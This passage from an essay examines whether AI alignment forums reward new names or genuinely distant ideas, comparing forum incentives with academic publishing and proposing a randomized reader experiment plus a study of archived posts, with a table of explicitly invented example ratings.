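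### No referee asks for familiar references

Uzzi and colleagues found that papers with more conventional references were more likely to be highly cited, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found that such papers were more likely to be accepted for publication. On a forum, no editor or referee can require authors to connect their posts to earlier work.

Without such a demand, an author can explain an idea that fits no existing literature, which is valuable if the idea really is new. The author can also skip the search that might have revealed an older version. A referee doesn't always know the older version either, but can ask for changes.

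Familiar material can still help a forum post. If conventional references help a paper mainly by making its new idea easier to understand, they should help forum readers too. If they help by placing the paper in a busy area with many potential citers, a post about a popular forum topic should likewise attract more links. The post would lose only the part of the advantage that comes from editors.

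It is also unclear what "conventional" means on a forum. A post that applies a standard idea from economics could combine links that no earlier post has combined, and would then count as highly novel on the forum's own network, even though an economist might recognise the idea immediately. Researchers would need to compare posts with the older literature in other fields to avoid counting reinvented ideas as new.

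### The closest comparison

Conceptual alignment research is most like the areas of psychology where constructs overlap. In both, people often work with ideas they can't observe directly, and it is hard to prove that two ideas are the same. Psychologists can at least compare answers to questionnaires, but two people writing about "agency" or "values" in alignment may have only their definitions to compare, and may interpret even those differently.

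The comparison with management research is weaker. Many management journals require a theoretical contribution, but a forum author can post a plain test of an old idea. If extensions are rare on the forums, the cause must be what authors enjoy, what readers vote for or what helps people's careers.

In mathematics, Jaffe and Quinn feared that announcing a theorem without a full proof would discourage others from completing the proof. A famous author who sketches an alignment proposal might likewise discourage others from finishing it. But mathematicians know what a finished proof would look like, so they can at least identify the missing steps, while readers of a conceptual proposal may disagree about whether anything is missing.

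Even the comparison with psychology applies mainly to conceptual posts. Researchers who run experiments on the same language models can compare their results, somewhat as clinicians compare patients' scores on a shared test. That gives them a practical reason to use each other's methods, regardless of what readers reward.

On this comparison, the forums could reward new names while ignoring ideas that are distant from what readers know. A new name for a familiar idea is easy to understand and repeat, and its author can seem original without asking readers to learn anything difficult. A distant idea is harder to understand and repeat, and may look like a mistake. If so, the claim that the forums "reward novelty" would be true of new names but not of distant ideas.

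### A study to separate names from ideas

An experiment could test this by presenting the same idea under different names. Its organisers would need to:

1. Choose 40 ideas that have not appeared on the forums. Half should be close extensions of known claims, such as a correction or a new test, and half should be distant from anything on the forums. People who know the older literature, including work outside alignment, would decide which is which without knowing the authors.
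2. Write each idea up twice, with the same claims, arguments, links and length. One version uses established terms or plain descriptions. The other coins a name and presents the idea as a new framework.
3. Randomly assign each forum reader one version of an idea, and hide the author's name and other people's votes.
4. First show only the title and opening lines and ask whether the reader would open the post. Then show the whole post and ask how they would vote and whether they would build on it.

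The table gives invented average ratings out of ten under three possible outcomes.

| Version | Readers reward distant ideas | Readers reward new names | Readers reward new names but mark down distant ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close extension, established terms | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Close extension, new name | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Distant idea, established terms | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Distant idea, new name | 6 | 6 | 5 |

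New terms are probably more common in posts that present distant ideas than in posts that extend existing work. An ordinary comparison of "novel" and "incremental" posts would therefore mostly compare the last row with the first. That comparison gives 6 against 5 in both of the first two outcomes, so it could not distinguish them. In the third outcome, both rows average 5, so the comparison would show no preference even though readers have two opposite ones.

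With 80 readers rating 20 posts each, every row would have 400 ratings. If the ratings were independent, that would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two rows. But ratings of the same post, or by the same reader, tend to be similar, so the study would need more readers and preferably more ideas, since twenty distant ideas is a small number to generalise from.

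Because each reader sees a randomly chosen version, a difference in how readers respond to the versions would show the effect of the name and presentation. But an idea's distance is not randomly assigned, and distant ideas may be worse on average. The organisers could ask separate experts to judge the quality of the arguments, but those experts may have the same difficulty with distant ideas as ordinary readers.

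Hiding other people's votes matters because readers on the live site may influence each other, so karma there is a poor substitute for independent opinions. The writer Gwern informally tested whether the first comment on a LessWrong post shifts the post's karma. The estimated effect was medium to large, but the data did not fit the statistical assumptions, so there may have been no effect.

An experiment can't show what happens over several years, so it would need a companion study of real posts. Kirchner and colleagues have shared a dataset of forum posts up to June 2022. All the posts are now more than four years old, and highly novel journal papers had overtaken others by that age. Researchers could draw a random sample, including posts with almost no votes, and have experts classify each one as a distant idea, a renamed idea, an extension or something else. They could then count the links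 and substantial comments each post received from other authors.

This second study would still miss extensions that people never wrote because they expected no reward. Asking authors which projects they had considered and dropped, and why, would give some idea of how many such extensions there are.
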